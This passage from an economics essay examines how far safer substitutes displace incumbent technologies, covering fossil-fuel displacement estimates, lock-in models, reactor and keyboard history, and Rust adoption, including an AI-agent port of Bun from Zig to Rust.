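The threshold rule takes the growth of the market as given, which is a strong assumption because a new source of supply can lower prices and lead people to buy more. The displacement coefficient measures how many fewer units of the old product are used for each unit of the substitute added, compared with what would have happened without the addition. A coefficient of 1 means full replacement, and 0 means that people use the substitute on top of the old product.

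Basic economics suggests that the answer will often lie in between. Suppose that the two products are interchangeable and sell at the same price, and that the substitute is still small. When more of it comes onto the market, the price falls. Buyers respond by using more in total, and the incumbent's producers respond by making less. If a 1 percent fall in price makes those producers cut output by *e*ₛ percent and makes buyers increase their purchases by *e*𝒹 percent, the displacement coefficient is

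*e*ₛ / (*e*ₛ + *e*𝒹)

If buyers want a fixed amount whatever the price, *e*𝒹 is zero and the coefficient is 1. If *e*ₛ is 1 and *e*𝒹 is 0.5, the coefficient is two-thirds. If *e*ₛ is only 0.2, because the incumbent's plants already exist and cost little to keep running, the coefficient drops to about 0.3, with *e*𝒹 still 0.5. An incumbent in that position can keep much of its sales by accepting a lower price.

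### What York found

In *Do alternative energy sources displace fossil fuels?* (2012), the sociologist Richard York tried to estimate the coefficient for energy from the historical record. He used data on most of the world's nations from 1960 to 2009 to test whether a nation that generated more non-fossil electricity per person also generated less fossil electricity per person. Growing economies tend to use more of both, so York controlled for each nation's income, and in some versions also for urbanization, manufacturing and the age of the population. He also adjusted for fixed differences between nations, such as coal deposits, and for changes that affected all nations in the same year, such as world energy prices.

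In the version with the widest coverage (132 nations), each extra kilowatt-hour of non-fossil electricity displaced only 0.089 of a kilowatt-hour of fossil electricity. At that rate, it would have taken more than 11 kilowatt-hours of non-fossil electricity to displace one of fossil electricity. With the extra controls, the figure fell to 0.079. For all energy, including fuel for heating and transport, the coefficients were 0.128 and 0.219. York found no significant difference between decades or between richer and poorer nations.

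Nuclear power had the largest coefficients, at 0.16 to 0.22, followed by hydroelectric power at about 0.09 to 0.10. Wind, solar and the other non-hydro renewables had no detectable effect, but York cautioned against reading much into that result because these sources supplied less than 4 percent of the world's non-fossil energy. York concluded that suppressing fossil fuels directly, for example with a carbon tax, would probably cut their use much more than adding alternatives.

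These numbers are good evidence against assuming a coefficient of 1, but they are much weaker as an estimate of what one more solar farm does. For example, a country might have a growing aluminium industry, which uses enormous amounts of electricity. If a new dam attracted the smelters by making power cheap, and its output went to them instead of replacing coal, that would be a real failure of displacement.

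But perhaps the smelters came first, and the country built a dam and a coal plant to supply them. In that case, the country might have built a second coal plant if it hadn't built the dam. Fossil and non-fossil power rise together in both cases, so it is hard to tell them apart with a regression on national totals. Income is only a rough control, because two countries with the same income can need very different amounts of electricity.

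### Later estimates disagree

Sikirica (2024), in *Where are Fossil Fuels Displaced by Alternatives?*, extended the data to 2021 and looked only at electricity, in 146 nations. She let each nation have its own displacement coefficient and estimated the average at 0.79, about nine times York's figure. At that rate, 1.27 units of alternative power would displace one unit of fossil power.

The twelve extra years can hardly explain such a gap, since Sikirica found no significant change over time in two of her three groups of nations. The gap more likely arises because averaging separate coefficients for each nation can give a very different result from fitting one coefficient to all the nations at once. But she reports that a more conventional model gave substantively the same findings, and she does not explain why her average differs from York's estimate.

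Sikirica mainly wanted to know how displacement varies with a nation's place in world trade. For the "core" nations, those most central to trade, the coefficient was 0.38, though the true value could plausibly be zero or close to 0.9. Displacement was significantly greater in the "semiperiphery", a middle group that includes Colombia, Vietnam and Morocco. Sikirica gives its coefficient as 1.25, but in her formula that number is the difference from the core, so the total is about 1.63. This would mean that each unit of new power removes more than one and a half units of old power, which is hard to take literally, and she herself warns against over-interpreting the coefficients for individual nations.

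Sikirica also raises the possibility that a substitute replaces another safer product instead of the dangerous one. In Germany, growth in renewable power has mostly made up for the closure of nuclear plants, which also emit no carbon dioxide when they generate electricity.

Liddle used data from 40 countries from 1985 to 2019 to estimate how much generation from coal and oil falls when wind and solar generation rises from one year to the next. The study used yearly changes instead of levels because two quantities that both trend upwards for decades can appear to be related when they are not. Liddle also left income out of the model, arguing that including it turns an estimate of displacement into an estimate of demand. Each extra unit of wind and solar generation was associated with about one unit less from coal and oil, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 units less for each extra unit of hydroelectric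 or natural gas generation.

| Study | Nations and years | What the new power displaces | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| York | 128 to 132, 1960–2009 | Fossil electricity | 0.08 to 0.09 |
| York | 128 to 132, 1960–2009 | All fossil energy | 0.13 to 0.22 |
| Sikirica | 146, 1960–2021 | Fossil electricity | 0.79 |
| Liddle | 40, 1985–2019 | Electricity from coal and oil | About 1 for wind and solar |

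Models of year-to-year changes also have a weakness, because they mostly miss slower growth in demand, such as a smelter attracted by cheap power five years later. Demand barely reacts to one windy year, and a power grid has to match supply to demand at every moment, so extra wind power almost automatically displaces another source, often coal. Liddle's sample also includes many rich countries where electricity use had stopped growing, which makes displacement easier to see. Gas counts as one of the alternatives, so the result does not show how renewables affect fossil fuels as a whole.

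New wind and solar power most likely displaces a good deal of coal in the short run and less in the long run, though the long-run figure is still very uncertain. Consistent with this, *How Much Does Increasing Non-Fossil Fuels in Electricity Generation Reduce Carbon Dioxide* reports that raising the amount of non-fossil electricity by 1 percent cuts the power sector's carbon emissions by only a third of a percent in the long run. Raising the non-fossil share of electricity by 1 percent cuts them by about three-quarters of a percent. This effect is larger because the share rises only when non-fossil electricity grows faster than fossil electricity. The paper adds that subsidies for renewables can increase demand for energy, in which case fossil fuel use may not decline much.

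### Electricity in 2025

Ember's figures for 2025 look far more favorable to the strategy than York's historical evidence. Low-carbon generation rose by 887 TWh, more than the 849 TWh rise in demand, and fossil generation fell by 38 TWh, or 0.2 percent. It was only the fifth year this century in which fossil generation did not rise. Lempriere (2026), in *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for 'first time ever'*, reports that Ember attributes the earlier falls to economic crises and other one-off shocks, such as the 2020 pandemic, and considers this the first fall caused by the growth of clean power.

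Solar's growth in 2025 equalled 75 percent of the growth in electricity demand. This figure compares two increases. People often quote it as a measure of displacement, but measuring displacement would require estimating how much electricity the world would have used, and how much coal it would have burned, if nobody had built the panels.

Ember estimates that fossil generation in 2025 would have been 30 percent higher without the growth of wind and solar since 2000. That is about 5,500 TWh, almost exactly what wind and solar produced in 2025, so the estimate in effect assumes a displacement coefficient of 1, meaning that each TWh of wind and solar replaces one TWh of fossil generation. With York's coefficient of 0.089, fossil generation would have been only about 3 percent higher. Given the later studies, the true figure is probably closer to Ember's, but it can't be determined from the 2025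 totals.

The 0.2 percent fall in world fossil generation in 2025 is also small enough for luck to matter. India's fossil generation fell by 52 TWh, more than the net fall worldwide, in a year when India had strong hydroelectric output and lower growth in demand than usual. If world demand had grown by 4.3 percent, as it did in 2024, fossil generation would have risen by more than 400 TWh with the same additions of clean power. But demand grew by 2.8 percent, close to the ten-year average of 2.7 percent, so 2025 was not an unusual year for demand. Ember expects fossil generation to level off and then decline consistently from the early 2030s if recent trends continue.

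### All energy, where fossil use still grew

Electricity is only about 22 percent of the energy that final users consume. The rest is mostly fuel that people burn directly in vehicles, boilers and factories, where solar panels cannot compete until someone replaces the engine or furnace with an electric one.

*Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new* (Evans and Nam, 2026) summarizes the Energy Institute's annual statistics for the whole energy system. Total energy supply rose by 1.7 percent in 2025, and oil, coal, gas and every low-carbon source reached record highs. But fossil fuels' share of the total fell to a record low of 86.2 percent. The city with the buses was in the same position, with a falling share and a growing fleet.

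The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, counts somewhat differently but reached a similar conclusion. Its *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources in* (2026) reports that energy demand grew by 1.3 percent and oil demand by 0.7 percent. Energy-related carbon dioxide emissions rose by about 0.4 percent.

Low-carbon sources had 13.8 percent of total supply, in a market growing at 1.7 percent a year. By the threshold rule, their combined growth rate, *b*, would have to exceed 1.7 / 13.8, or about 12 percent a year, for fossil use to fall. Wind and solar output grew well above that rate in 2025, at 18 percent, but nuclear and hydroelectric power grow much more slowly and pull the average down.

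But these totals make the position look worse than it is. The statistics count the energy in coal before a power station burns it, but they count solar energy only as the electricity produced. About two-thirds of the energy that enters the system turns into waste heat before it does anything useful. If a coal power station loses that much, each unit of solar electricity that replaces its output removes about three units of coal energy from the statistics.

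Part of the argument on LessWrong about whether solar power had succeeded also comes from how energy is counted. Solar's 2,778 TWh is roughly 1.7 percent of total energy supply, close to the 2 percent that Gietelink Oldenziel quoted, but almost 9 percent of electricity. Its share of the useful work that energy does is somewhere between the two.

Cars show another reason for delay, which is that old products can stay in use for years. Around one in four new cars sold in 2025 was electric, according to the IEA, but demand for oil still rose. Oil use depends on every car on the road, and a petrol car bought in 2015 may well run until 2030. Lempriere reports Ember's estimate that electric vehicles avoided 1.8 million barrels of oil demand a day in 2025, of which vehicles new that year accounted for 0.5 million. The substitute was therefore reducing oil demand, but not by enough to offset growth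 elsewhere. For any durable product, the threshold rule should be applied to the share of use, which can trail the share of sales by a decade.

### Plant-based meat

The same question arises within a single household for consumer goods such as plant-based meat, which imitates burgers, mince or sausages with protein from soya or peas. Its supporters hope to reduce harm to animals and the climate, but shoppers bear almost none of that harm themselves, so the product has to attract them with qualities they notice.

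Purchase records from American households show that most buyers of plant-based meat go on buying ordinary meat too. This does not prove that plant-based meat displaces nothing, as critics sometimes claim. Suppose a household used to eat ten beef burgers a month. If it now eats eight beef burgers and two plant-based ones, each plant-based burger has replaced one beef burger, and the displacement coefficient is 1. If it eats ten beef burgers and two plant-based ones, the coefficient is 0. In both cases the records show a household that buys both products. To tell the cases apart, a researcher would need to know how much meat each household bought before and after it took up the substitute, and how much similar households bought over the same period. Even then, the researcher could overestimate displacement, because someone who had already decided to eat less meat might try the plant-based burger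 for that reason.

The larger dispute is about what would happen if the products improved. Many supporters believe that people choose food mainly on price, taste and convenience, so a plant-based burger that matched beef on all three would replace most beef. Sceptics answer that people also care about familiarity, whether food seems natural and what their family and friends eat. In survey experiments that offer beef and plant-based burgers at the same price, most people still pick the beef, which tends to support the sceptics. But many respondents think the plant-based products taste worse, and their choices are hypothetical, so these experiments are weak evidence about a burger that nobody could tell from beef.

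Even on the supporters' own assumptions, equality with meat is a low target. In the buyer's calculation, equal price and taste set *P* and *U* to zero. If convenience is also equal and the shopper expects no benefit to her own health, she has no reason to switch, and even a small effort, such as learning to cook something new, is enough to stop her. Some shoppers would switch for the animals' sake if it required no sacrifice. To persuade the others, the substitute would have to be cheaper or better than meat, as the air-tyred bicycle was faster than the high-wheeler.

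## Why an early lead is hard to overturn, and how it can be

Many technologies, such as railway gauges and programming languages, become more useful as more people adopt them. For these technologies, the incumbent's existing users lower *U*, the substitute's extra usefulness, even if the substitute is the better design. A shopper choosing between beef and a plant-based burger, by contrast, doesn't need to know how many other people buy each one.

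The economist W. Brian Arthur built the standard model of how an early lead turns into lock-in. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, shows that small early accidents can settle a market on one technology, which is not necessarily the most efficient.

### Arthur's model

The model has two technologies and two kinds of adopter with opposite preferences. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks the technology worth more to them at that moment. A technology's worth to an adopter has a fixed part, which depends on the adopter's needs, and a part that grows with the number of people already using it.

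Suppose farmers and builders in a new town are buying trucks (the numbers are invented). Truck A is worth 15 points to a farmer and 10 to a builder, and truck B is worth 10 to a farmer and 15 to a builder. The trucks need different spare parts. Each truck already on the road adds 2 points to the value of another of the same type, because local garages stock more parts for it.

| Buyer | Worth of A | Worth of B | Choice | Trucks on the road (A–B) |
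|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Farmer | 15 | 10 | A | 1–0 |
| 2. Builder | 12 | 15 | B | 1–1 |
| 3. Farmer | 17 | 12 | A | 2–1 |
| 4. Farmer | 19 | 12 | A | 3–1 |
| 5. Farmer | 21 | 12 | A | 4–1 |
| 6. Builder | 18 | 17 | A | 5–1 |

The sixth buyer is a builder, but she chooses A because its lead of three trucks now outweighs her preference for B. Every later buyer will also choose A, since each purchase adds to its lead. If buyers 3 to 5 had been builders, B would have led 4 to 1, and even a farmer would then have chosen B, scoring it 18 points to A's 17.

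Until one truck leads by three, each buyer moves the lead up or down by one at random. If farmers and builders are equally common, one truck is certain to get three ahead eventually, which takes nine buyers on average. Without the extra 2 points, each truck would keep about half the market.

So far neither truck is better overall. Now suppose B improves faster, gaining 4 points for each earlier buyer while A still gains 2. The first five buyers make the same choices as before, and if one more farmer arrives before the next builder, the town still settles on A. Once there are 100 A trucks, the next buyer gets 210 or 215 points from buying another A. If those 100 had been B trucks, she would get 410 or 415 from buying another B. Everybody would be better off in a town full of B trucks, but nobody gains by being the first to switch.

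Arthur (1983) had already concluded in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, that rational individual choices can produce an inefficient result, and that knowing supply and demand is not enough to predict the final market shares. No one in the town considers harm to others when choosing a truck, so the town could just as easily settle on the one that injures more pedestrians.

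### What it costs to reverse a lead

Arthur found that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not be enough to change the outcome once a technology has won. The truck example shows how much timing matters. In the version where both trucks gain 2 points per earlier buyer, A might lead by 5 to 1 when the council decides it wants B. If the next buyers are all farmers, the first needs a subsidy of 13 points to choose B, the second needs 11, and the seventh needs only 1. After those seven sales, the council has spent 49 points, B leads by 8 to 5, and farmers choose B without a subsidy.

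If the council waits until A leads by 100 to 1, it has to subsidize 102 farmers at a total cost of 10,404 points. In this example, the cost grows with the square of the gap B has to close. A subsidy that is too small or ends too early has no lasting effect, because buyers go back to A.

The model also assumes that buyers don't look ahead, but Arthur found that foresight can make lock-in worse. A builder who expects A to win may buy it before it has a decisive lead, because she wants a truck that garages will still repair in ten years.

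Capping the benefit of popularity helps the substitute more. If popularity can add at most 4 points, A is worth at most 14 to a builder, who values B at 15 from the start, so both trucks survive. Lock-in therefore happens only when the benefits of popularity are large compared with the differences in what people want.

### Where the advantage comes from

Economists call these growing benefits increasing returns. Some come from learning, because manufacturers find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it, and engineers discover faults only after years of use. Others come from compatibility. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, gives the example of track gauge. A gauge is more valuable to a railway if more of the connecting railways use it.

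People also invest in skills that fit the established technology, and suppliers build factories and tools around it, as they have with the chips and software for today's AI methods. Regulators may write rules with the existing design in mind. As a result, a substitute can be safer and cheaper to run but have no one qualified to repair it.

In 1890, the economist Alfred Marshall reasoned that if several firms all have increasing returns, the market will go to whichever gets a good start, but he could not tell which one would. According to *W. Brian Arthur*, a profile on the Santa Fe Institute's website, Arthur addressed this by treating market growth as a process that random events can steer. The profile gives Facebook's victory over Myspace as an example of such a contest.

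A rival can't easily acquire what the incumbent's manufacturer has learned, but making its product compatible with the incumbent's is often easier. If truck B could use truck A's spare parts, B's buyers would benefit from every truck A on the road, and A's lead in the availability of parts would stop mattering.

### Light-water reactors

Nuclear power is a well-known case in which a safer technology may have lost. A reactor needs a coolant to carry heat away from the fuel, and most also need a moderator, which slows neutrons so that they split more atoms. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both. Britain and France began with graphite-moderated, gas-cooled reactors, while Canada used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen.

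The economist Robin Cowan used this history in 1990 to test the theory of lock-in. He traced the success of light water largely to the US Navy, which adopted it early and developed it heavily for submarines. Light water therefore had a long head start when a market for civilian nuclear power appeared, and it was entrenched by the time the other designs were ready.

Submarines need compact reactors. Power stations on land have plenty of room, but companies still enlarged the Navy's pressurized-water design for them, as Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* describes. The design had a head start because a government funded it for its own reasons, rather than because some customers happened to buy it first. This suggests that a government could also give a safer design a head start.

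There is fairly good evidence that light water won partly because of the Navy. *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) makes the stronger claim that light water blocked alternatives that were both safer and more economical. The argument that they were safer is plausible. A light-water core produces a lot of heat in a small space, and if it loses its water, the fuel can melt within hours, as happened at Three Mile Island in 1979. A core with a large mass of graphite heats up slowly, which gives the operators more time to respond.

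But graphite reactors also had serious accidents. A reactor at Windscale in England caught fire in 1957, and the Chernobyl reactor that exploded in 1986 used graphite as its moderator. These accidents don't refute the claim, because its supporters usually prefer gas-cooled reactors of a different design, but they show that moving away from light water did not guarantee safety.

The economic half is also doubtful. France gave up its gas-cooled design for light water in 1969, and Britain later chose light water for its Sizewell B station after decades of experience with gas. They may have switched because light water was better, or because American companies had already built so many light-water reactors that they could offer a cheaper and better-proven product.

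Most of the rival designs were never built in large numbers, so nobody knows how cheap or safe they would have become with as much practice as light water. That evidence would be missing whether light water had locked out a better design or the rivals had simply been worse.

### The QWERTY dispute

Some economists doubt that markets often get stuck with an inferior technology. If a rival is much better, they argue, somebody should be able to make money by organizing the switch. The rival's manufacturer, for example, can sell at a loss and train users for free at first, then recover the money once the product is popular.

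The dispute has centred on the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from the 1870s. August Dvorak, an American psychologist, patented a rival layout in 1936 that puts common letters under the strongest fingers. He estimated that a typist's fingers travelled 12 to 20 miles a day on QWERTY but about one mile typing the same text on his layout, according to *The Dvorak Keyboard*. If he was right about his layout's advantages, QWERTY would be a clear case of lock-in, since almost everyone still uses it.

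Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found almost no evidence that QWERTY was worse than the Dvorak keyboard. The most impressive support for Dvorak came from a wartime US Navy study of two groups of typists in training. The groups were not comparable, and the researchers measured their progress differently. They used the Dvorak group's speeds on the first and last days, but averaged the QWERTY group's speeds over the first four days and the last four. Averaging raised the QWERTY group's starting speed and lowered its final speed, which made its improvement look smaller.

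In 1956 Earle Strong ran another trial for the General Services Administration, which buys office equipment for the US government. He retrained ten QWERTY typists on the Dvorak layout, and they needed 100 hours of practice to regain their old speed. He then gave ten typists of equal ability further training on QWERTY while the Dvorak group continued training. *Dvorak keyboard layout* reports that he found no benefit from Dvorak in typing or training speed. Critics accused Strong of favouring QWERTY. The economist Ricard Torres argued in 2013 that Dvorak has definite advantages, so the question is not fully settled.

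Even a real advantage might not have justified retraining. Suppose Dvorak made people 5 percent faster. Someone who typed for two hours a day would save six minutes a day, and would need 1,000 working days, or more than four years, to recover the 100 hours of retraining. Most computers now let users change the layout for free, but very few people do, which probably means that any advantage is small.

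QWERTY is therefore poor evidence for lock-in to an inferior technology. Defenders of the theory can still reply that the sceptics' standard is too strict. It counts a lock-in as a mistake only if somebody could have corrected it at a profit, which excludes the most serious cases, where switching has become very expensive.

The hope of profit can lead companies to challenge a locked-in technology, but it depends on whether they can charge the people who benefit. A company that sells a faster keyboard can charge typists for the time they save, but a company that sells a safer reactor can't charge the people downwind for their lower risk of an accident. The profit motive therefore does much less to correct a lock-in when the incumbent technology's main fault is harm to people who don't buy it.

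### Memory errors and Rust

In programming, a safer technology has started to overcome two old incumbents, the languages C and C++. Programmers have used them since the 1970s and 1980s to write much of the world's operating systems, browsers and other basic software.

A running program keeps its data in the computer's memory, which is like a long row of numbered boxes. The program reserves boxes when it needs them and gives them back when it has finished. In C and C++, the programmer is responsible for doing this correctly. If a program reserves 20 boxes for a password and someone types 30 letters, the last 10 can overwrite whatever was in the next boxes. This is called a buffer overflow. If the program keeps using boxes it has given back, it may change data that another part of the program has since put there. This is called a use-after-free error. An attacker can use such mistakes, with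 carefully chosen input, to steal secrets or take control of the machine.

*Secure by Design* (2024), a Google paper, dates the first report of such a vulnerability to 1972. Programmers have had safe alternatives for decades. Java, for example, manages memory automatically. But it gives programmers less control over the machine than operating systems need, so *U* was negative for this kind of software.

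Rust, which reached its first stable version in 2015, offers similar control to C++ without most of the danger. Its compiler, which turns source code into something a machine can run, tracks which part of the code is responsible for each piece of memory. It reports an error if a program could use memory after giving it back. Rust programs also check while running that they stay inside the memory they reserved. Programmers can mark a block of code as "unsafe" to do things the compiler cannot check, such as communicating with hardware.

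Every source of increasing returns favored C and C++ over Rust. Companies had enormous amounts of code in those languages, programmers who knew them and tools that worked with them. Cybersecurity Dive reported figures from the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, showing that more than half of critical open-source projects used memory-unsafe languages in 2024. Earlier that year, the White House had asked the industry to change languages but had not required it to.

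Google moved Android, its phone operating system, toward safe programming languages without rewriting most of the old code. It wrote more of the new code in those languages instead. This works only if the old and new code can run together, so Google (2024) invested in tools that connect Rust with C++ and gave the Rust Foundation a million dollars for the same purpose. Programmers who choose Rust can then still use existing C++ code.

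### Why new code matters most

One might expect this to work slowly, since nearly all the old code remains. But memory errors are concentrated in recent code. As people use a program, they find its errors and fix them, and code that nobody changes gains no new ones. If errors survive for λ years on average, and each has the same chance of being found in any year, then

errors left after *t* years = errors at the start × *e*^(−*t*/λ)

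Google's simulation sets λ at 2.5 years, so half the errors are gone in about 1.7 years. Five-year-old code then has 7.4 times fewer errors per line than new code, which matches what Google saw in Android and its Chromium browser. An academic study of open-source software found slower decay, with 3.4 times fewer errors after five years.

A program might have 9 million lines of five-year-old C++ and 1 million lines of new code. If the old code has 10 errors per million lines, it has 90 errors. New C++ would have 74 per million, bringing the total to 164. Writing the new code in Rust instead would avoid nearly all of those 74, which is 45 percent of the program's errors, though only 10 percent of the code would be in Rust. If errors declined more slowly as code aged, as in the academic study, the figure would be 27 percent.

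In Google's simulation, the amount of code doubles every six years, and new code shifts to safe languages along a ten-year S-curve. By the end, the program contains more unsafe code than at the start but far fewer memory errors, because developers gradually fix errors in the old code. The harm from an old product that stays in use fades only if something repairs it. Cars are a much harder case, because a petrol car burns about as much fuel in its tenth year as in its first.

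However, the decay is measured from the errors people have found, and old code may look safe partly because few people are searching it. A new tool much better at finding old errors could reveal many that should be gone according to the formula.

### What happened in Android

Google began to favour memory-safe languages for new Android code around 2019. Memory errors made up 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities that year and 24 percent in 2024. Their number also fell, from 223 to a projected 36, according to Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024). By these figures, other vulnerabilities increased from about 70 to about 115, but the total fell by roughly half. In 2025 the share of memory errors dropped below 20 percent for the first time, according to Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025).

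Rust can only be part of the reason for the decline. Google reported the decline in 2022, when it was still adding very little Rust compared with C++. Much of the early improvement must have come from other causes, such as writing new code in Java and Kotlin, which are also memory-safe, and making the existing C and C++ harder to attack. Rust has become more important since then. Google's own programmers added about as much Rust as C++ to Android in 2024, and slightly more in the first three quarters of 2025.

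By then there was enough Rust in Android for Google to compare the two languages directly:

| Measure | Rust compared with C++ in Android |
|---|---|
| Memory vulnerabilities per million lines | About 0.2, against about 1,000 historically for C and C++ |
| Medium and large changes that had to be undone | About a quarter of the C++ rate |
| Time in code review | About 25% less |
| Revisions for a change of similar size | About 20% fewer |

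The figure of 0.2 comes from one error in 5 million lines, which Google found before release. One error is very little data, but chance alone can't explain the gap, because even an expected count of five or six would put the Rust rate at only about 1 per million lines. A bigger problem is that people have had much longer to find errors in the C and C++ code, so some errors in the newer Rust code may still be undiscovered. About 4 percent of the Rust code is in unsafe blocks, though Vander Stoep finds that even this part has fewer errors than C or C++.

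The other three measures are more relevant to the strategy because they affect the programmer directly. Undoing a change, known as a rollback, takes time and can hold up other teams. If using Rust avoids most rollbacks and shortens code review, programmers have reason to choose it even if they don't care about security, just as racing cyclists chose the air tyre for its speed.

Google allowed for the size of each change and compared largely overlapping groups of programmers, but it did not assign the languages at random. Some C++ changes may have been harder because they repaired old, complicated code, while programmers could use Rust for new components.

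All these figures come from Google, which has promoted Rust and helped pay for its development. Outsiders can check the vulnerability counts against Android's public security bulletins, but the review times and rollbacks come from internal records. Vander Stoep suspects that Rust reviews became faster between 2023 and 2024 because the team had gained experience with the language. If so, Rust has started to benefit from increasing returns of its own inside Google.

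### Porting Bun with AI agents

Google avoided the work of rewriting old code, but the amount of work a rewrite takes is changing. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version in Zig, a language that, like C, has programmers manage memory by hand. His team tested every change for memory errors and ran automated bug searches around the clock, but crashes and leaks kept appearing.

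*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how, in May 2026, Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, an AI model from Anthropic, to translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust. He spent about three hours with the model preparing a guide to translating each Zig pattern, then tried the method on three files before starting on the other 1,445. Up to 64 AI agents then worked at once. One agent wrote each piece of code, and at least two others, which could not see the first one's reasoning, checked it for mistakes.

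The first complete translation did not run. The agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failures in Bun's test suite, which contains more than a million checks. Eleven days after the start, the new version passed every test on all six combinations of operating system and processor. The model usage would have cost about $165,000 at list prices.

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to port Bun by hand, during which they could not have improved or repaired it. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely considers $165,000 a typical base salary at a mid-tier company. At that rate, the engineers' pay alone would have been almost half a million dollars. The agents did the job for about a third of that amount and in about 3 percent of the time. Sumner cared more about the time, and says the team would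 never have attempted the port by hand.

The Rust version fixed 128 bugs and ran 2 to 5 percent faster in his tests. Building the same project 2,000 times used 609 megabytes of memory instead of 6,745. The port also introduced 19 known faults, which the team has fixed. Most occurred where similar-looking code behaves differently in the two languages. Not all the improvement is due to Rust, because the team also reviewed the code and improved its tools for finding leaks.

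Sumner, who reported the result, works for Anthropic, which sells the model and bought Bun in December 2025. His estimate for a port by hand is also a guess. In a critical reply, *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), Zig's creator, Andrew Kelley, recalls that Sumner used to move fast, with mediocre engineering results. Haste may therefore have caused some of the errors. Sumner does not blame Zig and says that its other users don't have the bugs that Bun had.

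Few other projects could do a port like this as easily. Gergely thinks it takes a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough set of tests, and a willingness to spend a lot on AI without knowing how well it will work. Much old C and C++ code has poor tests, and the people who wrote it may have left long ago. Even Bun still depends on large C and C++ libraries.

For projects that meet these conditions, the port is good evidence that *S*, the cost of switching, can fall sharply. The same fall also makes it easier to leave a safer technology. Willison (2026) quotes Mitchell Hashimoto, a well-known software developer, who thinks that programming languages lock projects in less and less, and that this makes Rust expendable too. A team that can change languages in two weeks will stay with the safe language only as long as it prefers that language.

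## Making a safer technology competitive on purpose

Google's money helped Rust, but many programmers liked the language anyway, and it might have spread without that help, only more slowly. Whenever a safer technology catches up with its rival, the gap between them may have been closing before anyone tried to close it. Economists have described how deliberate support could make the difference, either by changing what inventors work on or by paying for enough production to bring the cost down.

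### Why research goes to the technology that is ahead

Directed technical change is the economic theory of why inventors work on one technology and not on another. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, applied it to pollution. In their model, an economy makes its output, *Y*, from a clean input, *C*, and a dirty one, *F*, such as renewable and fossil energy:

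*Y* = (*C*^*r* + *F*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (ε − 1)/ε

The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how easily clean and dirty energy can replace each other. If clean energy becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to dirty energy, the ratio of clean to dirty energy in use rises by about ε percent. To see what this means for a switch, suppose the economy goes from 50 units of each to 100 units of clean energy and no dirty energy.

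| ε | Output before the switch | Output after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 108 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 0 |

When the elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty energy is 10, the two are almost interchangeable, and giving up dirty energy reduces output by 7 percent. At an elasticity of 2, giving up dirty energy halves output. Below 1, the two are complements, meaning that production requires both, so the economy produces nothing without dirty energy.

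Scientists in the model work on whichever technology promises more profit. A successful scientist improves an existing machine by a fixed percentage, so her invention is worth more if the machine was already good. It is also worth more if many people work with such machines. When ε is above 1, both effects favour the more advanced technology. The input from the backward technology is scarcer and sells for more, which raises the profit from improving that technology, but not by enough to offset the other two effects, so scientists work on the advanced one.

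If clean and dirty research are equally likely to succeed, the profit from clean research divided by the profit from dirty research is roughly

*a*^((1 − α)(ε − 1))

where *a* is the productivity of clean technology divided by that of dirty technology, and α is machines' share of income, which Acemoglu and colleagues set at one-third. Suppose that ε is 4 and that clean technology is half as productive as dirty. The exponent is then 2, so clean research earns only a quarter as much as dirty research. Scientists all choose dirty technology, it improves further, and next year clean research pays even less. This is lock-in again, but it comes from inventors' choices and would occur even if buyers gained nothing from each other's purchases.

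A government could break the pattern in this example by raising the profits of clean research about fourfold. Every scientist would then switch to it. If clean technology improved by 2 percent a year while dirty technology stood still, it would catch up after about 35 years. From then on, clean research would be more profitable without government support, so the support could end.

Waiting makes this more expensive. After ten more years of progress in dirty technology, the government would have to raise the profits of clean research almost sixfold, and the subsidy would have to last 45 years instead of 35. The cost is lower if progress in the existing technology also improves its replacement. Among the AI designs Demski suggested, one adapted from today's generative AI would benefit from most advances in that field, while one built on a new theory would benefit from fewer.

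### When temporary support is enough

Moving research to clean technology doesn't guarantee that people use less of the dirty input. In the long run, use of the dirty input is proportional to the productivity of clean technology raised to the power 1 − (1 − α)ε. With α at one-third, use therefore falls as clean technology improves if ε is above 1.5, and rises if ε is below 1.5.

| ε | Effect on dirty use when clean productivity doubles | What it takes to avoid disaster |
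|---|---|---|
| 4 | Falls by about 70% | A temporary research subsidy |
| 1.2 | Rises by about 15% | Permanent intervention |
| Below 1 | Research does not stay on the clean side | An end to economic growth |

Cheap solar power makes people richer, and they may spend some of the money on flights. If planes can run only on kerosene, better solar panels can therefore increase kerosene use. When the elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty energy is 1.2, enough activities are like flying that total dirty energy use grows, even though clean energy takes a growing share. Clean energy can replace dirty energy in nearly every use when the elasticity is 4, and the switch continues after the subsidy ends. Even then, the environment has to be healthy enough at the start to survive the transition.

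The outlook is worst when the elasticity is below 1. More people then work with the backward technology's machines, so market size favours that technology, as prices do. These two effects outweigh the advantage of improving machines that are already good, so scientists work on whichever technology is behind. A subsidy for clean research has no lasting effect, because once clean technology catches up, scientists divide their work between the two and both keep growing.

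Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the effect of ε with rough figures for world energy. With ε at 10, the best policy moves all research to clean technology at once, and clean energy supplies 90 percent of the total within 30 years. With ε at 3, reaching that share takes more than 100 years, even if research switches immediately. In one version with ε at 10, a carbon tax alone would have to start 40 times higher than one combined with a research subsidy, because it would have to redirect scientists as well as cut current pollution.

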